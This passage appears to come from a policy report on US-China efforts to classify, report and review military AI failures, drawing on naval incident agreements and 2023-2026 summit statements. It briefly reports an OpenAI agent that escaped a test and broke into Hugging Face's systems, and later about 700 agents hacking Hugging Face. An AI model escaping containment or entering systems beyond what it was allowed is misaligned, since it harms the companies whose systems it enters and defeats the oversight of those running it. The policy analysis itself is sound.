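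| Accidental or unauthorised destruction | None |

An identifiable error in the model is the best match, but it describes only part of what happened. The chatbot's wrong answer became dangerous only because neither the analyst nor the report's first readers checked it. If officials recorded the case only as a model error, they might ask engineers for a more accurate chatbot and leave the rules on checking unchanged.

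Sisson's four types of government use do not cover what the analyst did. They describe disrupting or destroying something, while the analyst was trying to answer a question. Her general description of the initiation phase is broader and includes a government's decision to use AI in a way it does not know is dangerous. An analyst's unchecked use of a chatbot would fit that description if one employee's choice counts as a government decision. The gap is therefore more in her list of types than in the model as a whole, and she could close it by adding a type for people who act on AI-generated information without adequate checks.

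The later phases of Sisson's model fit the boarding less well, because in the model other states see an AI-enabled system do something. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen American troops climbing onto a ship, with nothing to suggest that a chatbot was involved. It would have assumed, correctly, that commanders had ordered the boarding. Jiang's hotline would let a government say that an AI operation was accidental or unauthorised, but the boarding would have been neither. The Americans would have needed to say that they had boarded the ship deliberately because of a mistake, which is more embarrassing and harder to believe.

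Sisson lists deaths, injuries and physical damage as effects, which leaves out the anger that the *Yinhe* inspection caused in China. The case never reached the effect phase because the Americans called off the boarding, so a taxonomy of completed crises would omit it. Negotiators should include near misses in any incident list, because a near miss can reveal the same faults as a completed crisis without anyone dying.

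Sun's reports on unexplained errors might also have missed the case. They would record decisions that differed from what people expected, but the false report seems to have looked believable to its readers, so nobody would have had a reason to log it until officials went back to the evidence.

Sisson's list has another gap, in that it covers only military systems and governments. Xiao's reply helps here by mentioning an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such an agent entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might blame the US government for an intrusion it had not ordered. Sun suggested classifying crises partly by who starts them, including non-state actors. Members of both teams also wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, so the dialogue has addressed the subject.

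### New risks or known ones

Experts had already identified most of the risks that the dialogue's published work describes. In January 2021, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that scholars in both countries had suggested AI might make combat too fast for people to control (CNAS 2021). Chinese scholars called this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans called it "hyperwar". The year before, CSET had found Chinese authors writing about deceptive inputs and unintended escalation. Over-reliance on AI was also a familiar subject by the time Modern Diplomacy published *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), an opinion article on US-China cooperation.

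Sisson writes in a closing comment that discussions of military AI tend to be either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to be useful. Her model, which was not mainly meant to discover risks, starts from general concepts. She wanted it to discourage "descriptions of events (actual and imagined)" so that people would discuss the values behind their decisions. This is a sensible way to help rivals talk, because arguments about real events can quickly turn into arguments about blame.

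Reasoning from general concepts is a poor way to find emergent risks, because they depend on the details of use. Someone reasoning this way might well think of an error in a model, but would be less likely to predict that AI formatting could disguise a chatbot's answer. The ship case exposed a gap in Sisson's list within about six months of her essay.

A few of the participants' ideas are less familiar. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi warns about leaders who rely too much on information from "AI-supported organizations or personnel". This describes the commanders' position in the ship case fairly well. The collection came out after the near-boarding but before CNN revealed it, so Qi very probably did not know about the case. He gives the warning in a long sentence that also covers bias, bad data and cyberattacks, and he does not suggest a remedy for this problem.

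Dong Ting writes in the same collection that future influence operations may target machines more than people. Poor material posted online today could inform a chatbot's answer about Taiwan years later, and the person asking might never see the original. Chinese journal authors had already warned about contaminated training data, so this is a variation on a known risk, but Dong proposes a different remedy. Dong wants governments to publish more of their official records in machine-readable form so that models have reliable material to draw on.

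Dong also says that US-China discussions of AI have barely covered disinformation. This is surprising, because Schneider included it among the dialogue's scenarios and Brookings raised the problem of deepfakes in 2024. Perhaps the two teams worked through one or two scenarios without making proposals.

The published work contains no clear example of a category of risk that nobody had named before. It describes some less familiar ways for known risks to occur, such as a forged message on a crisis channel, but an outsider cannot tell whether these ideas came from the talks or from one participant's own reading. So far, the dialogue seems to have been better at sorting and explaining risks than at discovering them.

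The private record could change this judgment. If the teams published their early memos on how AI fails, outsiders could compare them with later lists and see whether either side added a risk after reading the other's. If the teams published the scenarios each side proposed, without names, outsiders would also have some of the evidence about different fears that Schneider mentioned. But the participants spoke more freely because they expected privacy, so they may have good reasons to refuse.

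### Working without the secret cases

The participants' greatest disadvantage is that they cannot discuss most of the failures they want to prevent. Sisson and Jiang published their September proposals about a week before CNN's story on the ship and presumably did not know about the incident. A rule that only people may initiate cyberattacks would not have stopped the false report. Former officials such as Kahl may remember earlier failures, but they cannot describe secret ones to Chinese colleagues, and what they remember becomes less relevant as the software changes.

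Without access to secret records, the experts cannot estimate how often military AI fails or say which failures are most common. The cases they can study are mostly American, so a list built from them will probably cover American chatbots better than Chinese drone swarms. But they can define categories, design reporting forms and run wargames without a security clearance. They can also test a form on public cases, as in the ship example, and correct it before officials have to use it in a crisis.

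Officials with access could then test the experts' list against their own secret failures. Each government might tell the other only that some of its cases did not fit the list, and roughly what category was missing. If American officials had done this with the ship case in the summer of 2026, the Chinese would have learned that the list needed a category for unchecked intelligence reports, but not which ship the Americans had nearly boarded.

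## Why rivals share or withhold information about failures

The American or Chinese government would have to decide that the benefits of disclosure outweighed the risks before its officials could tell the other side even roughly what had gone wrong with a secret system. Explaining a failure may prevent a clash, because the rival learns that an alarming act was not an attack. But it also confirms a weakness and may show the rival how to exploit it.

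### What a disclosure saves and costs

Suppose an armed drone malfunctions and flies low over another country's warship. If the drone's government says nothing, there is a 2 percent chance of a clash in which it would lose 1,000 units, an invented measure combining lives, ships and money. Explaining the malfunction would lower the chance to 1 percent. The government's expected loss would fall from 20 units to 10, so the explanation is worth 10 units to it.

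An engineering report on the fault could help the rival send other drones off course. The government puts that harm at 15, more than the 10 it would gain from disclosure, so it withholds the report. A bare notice that the flight was unintended does only 3 units of harm, mostly through embarrassment, so the government sends it and ends up 7 units better off.

This assumes that a bare notice calms the rival as well as a full report would. A sceptical rival would be harder to calm, but the notice is still worth sending if it cuts the chance of a clash by more than 0.3 percentage points. In a crisis, the chance of a clash might be 6 percent, and an explanation that halved it would be worth 30, enough to justify even the full report. But disclosure might also do more harm in a crisis, because the rival could use the information within days.

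A clash would harm both countries, so each government's disclosures benefit both. Suppose each country has one such failure a year, a clash would do 1,000 units of harm to each, and only a full report is convincing. Each report then benefits each government by 10 units but does 15 units of harm to the one that makes it. The table shows one government's result relative to a year when neither discloses anything.

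| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Government discloses | +5 | −5 |
| Government stays silent | +10 | 0 |

The government is 5 units better off if it stays silent, whatever the rival does. Both governments therefore stay silent, although both would gain from an exchange. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeating the exchange every year can change the result. If each government will stop sharing for good once the other withholds something, a government that withholds gains 10 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps sharing gains 5 each year the exchange lasts. If the exchange has an even chance of continuing each year, sharing yields an expected total of 10, the same as withholding. If the chance is higher, sharing is better. Regular meetings can therefore make governments more willing to disclose failures, though doubts about whether the next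 meeting will happen can reduce that willingness.

But the threat to stop sharing discourages withholding only if each side can tell when the other has withheld something. When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it, but Beijing had no obvious way of knowing that a chatbot's mistake had nearly sent American troops onto a Chinese ship until CNN reported it. Washington could have kept quiet about the case for years and still looked cooperative.

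Governments also have reasons not to mention each other's failures. If American officers told the PLA that one of its drone swarms had lost contact with its controllers, the PLA would learn that the Americans could monitor the link.

### Accidents as alibis

A bare notice of a failure is easy to send, so a government could also use one to lie. It could order an attack, say that its software had malfunctioned, and hope that the victim would hesitate.

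Suppose the injured side initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. The other government would admit a real accident nine times in ten, and would falsely claim an accident after six in ten deliberate attacks. The claim should then raise the injured side's estimate that it was an accident from 50 percent to only 60 percent. If attackers lied one time in ten, the estimate should rise to 90 percent.

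Leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts whose proposals The Straits Times described in September 2026. A text from Tsinghua CISS warns that a government could mistake a genuine failure for a deliberate act. Sending more notices of failures might reduce that risk, but it would also make a false claim of failure more plausible, because everyone would know how often military AI fails.

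Sun Chenghao wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling genuine failures from hostile acts. But the best evidence, such as a drone's internal logs, is also what a military would most want to hide. Logs can be forged too, and an attacker could write software that fails when the attacker wants it to.

Actions may be more convincing than data. A government could recall the rest of a swarm, ground every drone of the same type, or report the fault before the other side noticed it. These steps would hurt an attacker more than an honest government, because the attacker wants the operation to continue. A record of truthful notices would also help, since a lie would make later notices less credible. But that record is a much weaker reason to trust a claim about a large attack than one about a small incident, because a government starting a war may not care whether its later notices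 are believed.

### Telling which systems use AI

Governments might prefer to limit dangerous systems instead of explaining their failures. History suggests that whether they can agree on limits depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell a military technology from its civilian counterparts, and on how much else inspectors would see. In 1922 the main naval powers limited their battleships without inspecting each other's shipyards, because a battleship's guns and armour make it easy to tell from a cargo ship. Nuclear plants are harder to judge from outside, since the same equipment can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. States still accepted inspections of them, partly because inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces.

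Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage, and they failed. An apparently peaceful satellite might be able to disable another one, and inspections to check for this would have exposed satellites that armed forces used for many other purposes.

AI is more like the satellites than the battleships. In his reply to Sisson's model of a crisis, Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem": software for a cyberattack may sit on both civilian and military networks, and a military drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. Inspectors who examined the software closely enough to tell the difference could learn how to defeat it.

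The same problem affects reports of failures. If a Chinese drone struck an American ship, the Americans might not be able to tell whether the cause was a trained model, a remote pilot or a broken rudder. A promise to report all "AI incidents" would let either side avoid reporting an awkward failure by calling it human error. A safer rule would require reports of events both sides can observe, such as any uncrewed vehicle hitting or nearly hitting the other's ship, and leave the cause to be discussed later. But this rule would miss mistakes by decision-support software, such as the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo, because the other side may see nothing unusual until people act on the mistake.

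### The 1963 hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so their leaders could reach each other quickly. War on the Rocks notes that Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation.

A notice to a rival can be useful without revealing secrets. During the 1967 war, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war. The message called the *Liberty* an auxiliary ship and did not mention its intelligence work.

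The hotline had no regular review to identify new problems. Washington and Moscow expanded the arrangements around it through later agreements, as these became important. In 1987 they agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to crises over information technology. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

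The two wars and the 2016 warning show that the hotline could work when relations were bad. They are weaker evidence that governments will report their own failures, because Johnson was explaining a deliberate order and Obama was complaining about Russian behaviour.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The closest precedent for reviewing failures together is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. In the late 1960s their ships had bumped each other, and their aircraft had flown threateningly close. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, the agreement required commanders to avoid collisions, keep surveillance ships at a safe distance and refrain from simulated attacks. Each navy had to give three to five days' notice of most actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchanged information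 about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and their delegations met every year to review how the agreement was working.

None of this required either side to reveal much secret information. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or its weapons, and both sides could already see most of what they complained about. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. These encounters were dangerous, but submarines depend on staying hidden, and a report of a near collision could have revealed where one had been and how closely it could follow another. Negotiators on military AI might well leave out nuclear command systems for the same reason.

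Vice Admiral Weinel, who headed the first American review delegation, also tried to make frank discussion easier. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that in 1973 he told his team to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to avoid even appearing to look for them. When the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing, he joked that the Americans had not finished searching it. His counterpart, Admiral Alekseyev, afterwards went around telling people how honest Weinel was.

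That first review led to a protocol, signed in May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. The two sides had decided that the agreement would work better if it covered these ships too. Later reviews dealt with newer behaviour. In 1983 John Lehman, the US secretary of the navy, said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, American officers raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans changed their own procedures after the Soviet side complained about how American aircraft joined up with its bombers, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022).

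The reviews thus brought up problems that the agreement had left out or covered only in general terms. These were new forms of aggressive manoeuvring, a danger both navies already knew about, rather than new categories of risk. But changing how a fighter approaches a bomber can still save lives, and reviews of military AI could likewise be worthwhile even if they only identify new forms of known dangers.

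They did not catch every problem. The agreement did not cover territorial waters, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The two governments then negotiated a common interpretation of the rules on passing through such waters. The agreement also required ships to keep a safe distance without specifying one, so officers could disagree about how far that was. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes that the choice between fixed distances and general rules of conduct was still unresolved 45 years after the 1972 signing.

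Bad relations tested the reviews several times. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly violating the agreement around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then say the United States had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for the violations. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment.

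A harder test of the agreement came in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the American admiral commanding the Pacific Fleet said the harassment stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegates conciliatory at the 1984 review.

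Part of the explanation may be that the Soviet navy liked the arrangement. An American delegate, Captain Edward Melanson, thought it valued dealing directly with the US Navy because this set it apart from the other Soviet services. In 1980 Soviet naval officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The PLA's leaders would probably be less comfortable with a service that protected its own relationship with the Americans, because control of the armed forces matters so much to the party.

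Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This is only moderate evidence that the agreement caused the decline. Most of the testimony comes from Americans who took part in the reviews or, like Lehman, ran the navy that conducted them. Better relations in the 1970s may also have helped, but if they were the whole explanation, incidents should have risen again when relations worsened after 1979.

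The meetings continued, with interruptions, long after the Soviet Union collapsed. In June 2016 the two navies met in Naples after a year of close encounters, and the U.S. Navy's chief said the Americans had used the meeting to tell the Russians that their behaviour was unhelpful, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, but the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records that delegations met there in May 2021. A year later, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Winkler wrote that the strain could justify withdrawing from such agreements, but that they were meant for just this kind of tension.

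### The US-China maritime agreement

The United States and China created a weaker arrangement in January 1998. The *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* and China's Ministry of National Defense (1998), usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, provides for annual meetings, working groups of specialists and special meetings on particular concerns, but sets no rules for how ships or aircraft should behave. Suggested topics include search and rescue, communication between ships that meet, and ways to avoid accidents at sea.

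The two sides must agree on the agenda of each annual meeting, so either can keep off it a subject it doesn't want to discuss. This matters because they disagree about the law of the sea as well as seamanship. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* presents the agreement as one American response to the legal dispute, alongside diplomatic protests and continued operations in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Washington thinks its forces are allowed to operate there, but Beijing objects to much of what they do.

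For the United States, safer encounters are only an improvement. A Chinese officer might see a disadvantage in them, because some risk of a collision may discourage the Americans from coming so close. If Beijing valued this deterrent at 12 units and the clashes avoided at 10, it would turn down an arrangement that made encounters safer. A military that wants an opponent to stay away from its AI-enabled drones may also have a reason not to explain exactly how safely they behave.

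Outsiders cannot tell whether the meetings brought up unforeseen problems. Under the agreement, the two sides keep the details confidential, although they may release an agreed summary. Confidentiality probably makes officers more candid, but it prevents outsiders from finding a Chinese or American equivalent of Lehman's examples.

The public record of encounters is discouraging. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2009 Chinese vessels obstructed the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. Pedrozo (2012) lists officers and scholars who wanted the two countries to adopt an incidents-at-sea agreement like the US-Soviet one, even though the maritime agreement already existed. In 2014 the two militaries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea,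 and in 2015 they agreed on rules for encounters in the air, but those rules are not binding.

These cases show that meetings are a poor substitute for rules, because a delegation with no rule to cite can only say that it disliked what a pilot did. The meetings may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many collisions they prevented.

The agreement has also worked badly when relations were poor. In December 2020 a Chinese delegation did not attend a scheduled virtual meeting after the two sides argued about the agenda. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime meetings, the defence policy talks and planned talks between theatre commanders. It did so while holding large exercises around Taiwan, when the chance of an accident was unusually high. Chinese officials also refused American calls during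 the balloon crisis of February 2023.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore the same three channels, including the maritime meetings, which had been suspended for about 15 months. China had made the return of these meetings part of a wider argument about American behaviour. The South China Morning Post's *China confirms it is working with US to restore military communication channels* quotes Wu Qian, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, as saying the channels would resume "on the basis of equality and respect". A month earlier, he had urged Washington to respect China's core interests.

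In 1980 the US Navy was angry with the Soviet navy and went to Moscow to say so, because the review was the place for complaints. In 2022 China's complaint was about Taiwan, and it could withhold the maritime talks in protest. An agreement is harder to use this way if both sides would miss what it gives them. The Soviet navy seems to have valued its reviews, but it is unclear what the PLA would have missed most about the maritime talks.

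### A proposed dialogue on AI incidents

In September 2026, as officials prepared to discuss AI risks, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a permanent forum based partly on the maritime agreement. It would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and taxonomies of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
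- establishing procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would oversee military and civilian subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Godek and Elmgren would introduce the parts in phases. They would adapt existing defence channels, including the maritime agreement and the telephone link between the two defence ministries, to cover military AI in the physical world. An officer who already handles near collisions would also handle collisions involving drones, and people could report a collision without first arguing over whether AI was involved.

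The four functions differ greatly in how much they would reveal. Shared definitions reveal almost nothing, and the Brookings and Tsinghua experts have already done some of the work on them. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS suggests starting with three broad groups of risks: misuse by people outside governments, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. A notification can be as brief as the notice about the stray drone. Routine information sharing could be harmless or very sensitive, depending on the content. A joint review after an incident would probably reveal the most, because the two sides would naturally ask why the system failed.

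A review is also the function most likely to find something new. A bare notice of a failure would not show, for example, that formatting software had hidden a chatbot's mistake. The two sides might reveal less by reviewing procedures instead of software. In the ship case, American officers could have described how they would check AI answers in future, without naming the model or the intercepts it had used.

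Negotiators would have to settle many practical details. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices in designing any reporting system:

- its purpose
- who sends and receives reports
- what types of incident count
- whether harm must have occurred
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report

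They developed these choices from existing research and examined nine cases from other fields. They focus on general-purpose AI, which includes many civilian uses, but most of the choices also apply to military AI.

For two rival militaries, the most important question is probably whether a failure must cause harm to be reported. Near misses such as the ship case should be reported, but neither side would want to report thousands of wrong chatbot answers. A reasonable threshold might be any AI failure that led a commander to prepare to act against the other country's forces or ships.

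Anonymity would work differently between governments than within one country, where a pilot or nurse who reports a mistake may need protection from an employer. A government receiving a report would know which country sent it, but would not need to know which unit made the mistake or which officer noticed it. Each military would still need a protected way for its own staff to report faults to their superiors, because its government cannot share failures that officers have hidden from it.

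Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime agreement only partly supports this. It has lasted since 1998, but it was unavailable when it might have been most useful. Their proposal would also cover much more than encounters between ships and aircraft at sea. Officials setting up the incident channel that Washington announced that month, and the military working group of November, face many of the same choices.

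### When talks become the goal

Critics have good reasons to doubt that such a forum would change much. The article in War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself and distract from any practical benefit. Officials may start to treat holding the next meeting as the achievement, and avoid awkward subjects so that it can take place. One test is whether a meeting changed any procedure. The Soviet-American reviews pass this test if Lehman was right about the bombers. Outsiders cannot apply it to the US-China meetings because they are confidential, so it is hard to know whether those talks have become an end in themselves.

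The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the lack of meaningful progress at the first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, partly to mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and diplomacy. Xiao described a similar gap between expertise and authority. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* thought the absence of companies was a weakness of the official plans.

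China may also distrust the purpose of the talks. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests that Beijing may see proposed agreements as a disguised way to contain it, and compares this to China's apparent preference for catching up in nuclear weapons before negotiating about them. A weaker side has more to fear from revealing faults, since a stronger rival may be better able to exploit them. That is a reason to keep the exchange small. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and is not meant as an arms control deal.

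A smaller forum would still be vulnerable to suspension. If the United States valued a channel more than China did, China could suspend it, lose less than the United States, and ask for a concession in return for restoring it. American officials who publicly plead with China to answer their calls may lead it to demand a larger concession. The United States has used the same tactic, restricting military contacts with China after a US and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

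A partial reply in War on the Rocks is that a rival's departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning. In August 2022, however, China announced the cancellations openly, and the exercises around Taiwan had already made its anger obvious, so the warning was probably of little value compared with what both sides lost.

A notification procedure would be harder to use as leverage if it did not depend on a scheduled meeting. The Soviet and American navies could send complaints through their attachés at any time, without first agreeing on an agenda. The United States and China could allow written notices of AI incidents in the same way, perhaps on a form like Qi's. Either government could still ignore a notice. But in the stray drone example, sending a notice has a downside of 3 and, if it works, a benefit of 10. It is therefore worth sending whenever there is more than a 30 percent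 chance that someone with authority will read it in time and believe it.

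## What the two governments have agreed since 2023

American and Chinese leaders first agreed to hold official talks on AI in November 2023. Three years later, the two governments have a shared statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a promised channel for reporting incidents. Before either government can send a notice about a failed AI system, they have to agree where to send it and which failures it should cover. The main evidence of a wider agreement on military AI is what one American official said on television.

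### Geneva and the nuclear statement

At their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channels that China had cut off in 2022. On AI, they agreed only that officials would meet to discuss the risks of advanced systems.

The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to a Bulgarian summary, 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* (2024), Chinese state radio called the exchange professional and constructive but said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector.

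American critics mostly blamed the poor result on inadequate preparation. In the article *AI*, Sun and Zhang (2024), two researchers at Tsinghua's CISS, put more of the blame on American technology policy. They thought that arguments over sanctions had crowded out discussion of urgent risks, and that the two sides had expected different results. They wanted the next round to work through specific scenarios and suggested the militarisation of AI as one possible subject. The two governments did not hold another formal meeting on AI for more than two years.

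When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. Both governments published these points in similar words, so this is their best-documented agreement on military AI.

The nuclear statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the software that informs that decision. If a president ordered a nuclear strike because an AI-enabled warning system wrongly reported an attack, a person would still have made the decision. Sun later suggested extending the principle to other nuclear powers, including Russia, and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, according to the aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The newsletter credits the Geneva talks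 with producing the statement, and members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also claim some credit.

### How AI joined the trade talks

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue* reports. He did not describe its scope, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Neither man mentioned the two countries' armed forces in these remarks.

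Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they did not begin for about 18. In the meantime, AI incidents became a topic for the talks partly because civilian AI agents broke into outside systems. The most notable case was in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

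Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The same round covered tariffs, a trade council and an investment council. AI had therefore become one item in a trade negotiation, and economic officials were in charge of it on both sides.

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed the channel. As a separate matter, the two governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according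 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The two governments did not settle what to call the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. Two days later, Guo still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

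This could matter in an incident involving a drone that uses a simple model to recognise ships. The channel could cover that model if "SI" means all AI, as the Trump administration uses the term, but someone who took the words literally might think the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

Trade officials can reach their leaders quickly and control things the other side wants, though they may be a poor choice for discussing weapons. China suspended the maritime talks in 2022, but it might be slower to suspend a mechanism that also covers tariff cuts on $30 billion of its exports.

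The disadvantage is that either side could bargain over safety. A government might offer to share information about an incident in return for a lower tariff, or withhold it after a new restriction on chips. This has not clearly happened so far. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and China objected, but the presidents still discussed AI three days later.

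### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told the business channel CNBC the next day that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, contain three different promises.

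In the first, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This covers every decision, however small, but "involved" is a weak requirement, because a person who chose an area for a drone to patrol has been involved in whatever the drone decides there.

Bessent's second promise was that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is stronger because it rules out autonomy in major actions, but it seems to permit it in minor ones.

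He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This version concerns only the launch, so it would still be met if a general ordered an attack and a swarm then chose every target. The promise would change very little, because hardly any government would want software to start a major operation by itself.

Bessent was speaking in an interview and may not have meant to make these distinctions, but no other text shows which promise the presidents made. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), first published by The Epoch Times, reports that the White House did not respond when the newspaper asked for more detail.

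The Chinese account is different. Global Times (2026), relying on Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not say that Trump agreed to this, and it does not mention weapons, military decisions or autonomy.

| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
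| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Much the same | Written accounts from both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI | American interview; Chinese press briefing |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and a channel for AI incidents | American fact sheet; Chinese statements |
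| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in "any military decisions"; no autonomy for "major military actions" | AI "always remains under human control" | American interview; Chinese state media account |

The gap has at least two plausible explanations. The presidents may have discussed weapons and reached an understanding that Beijing chose not to publish. Or Xi may have made his general remark about human control, and Bessent may have described it as a military agreement when he listed the trip's achievements. The public evidence does not rule out either explanation.

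Bessent's claim is believable because China has called for human control of military AI since 2021 and American policy already requires human judgment over the use of force. Neither president would have had to give up much, so the agreement is a poor test of whether either military would accept a new limit.

At a White House press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. During the Shenzhen trip he said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. None of these remarks, as reported, refers to weapons.

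The two governments can agree on exact wording when they want to. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity". The American fact sheet in September changed this to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same phrase Guo used two days after its release. Officials who could agree to add "respect" could probably also have agreed on a sentence about military AI if both leaders had wanted to publish one.

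In Shenzhen, the United States and China agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The plan could include a commitment on military AI, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it will.

### What counts as "major"

Neither government has published a definition of a major military action. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how the understanding would work.

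A limit based on size, such as the number of weapons or troops, would not cover small operations that can start a crisis. The 2001 collision near Hainan involved two aircraft, and nobody would have called the Chinese pilot's flight a major operation. Nor would such a limit apply if one autonomous drone sank a patrol boat by mistake.

Expected deaths would be a better measure of harm, but commanders would have to estimate them before an attack. If software produced the estimate, an error could make a dangerous attack look minor and also take the person who might have noticed the mistake out of the decision.

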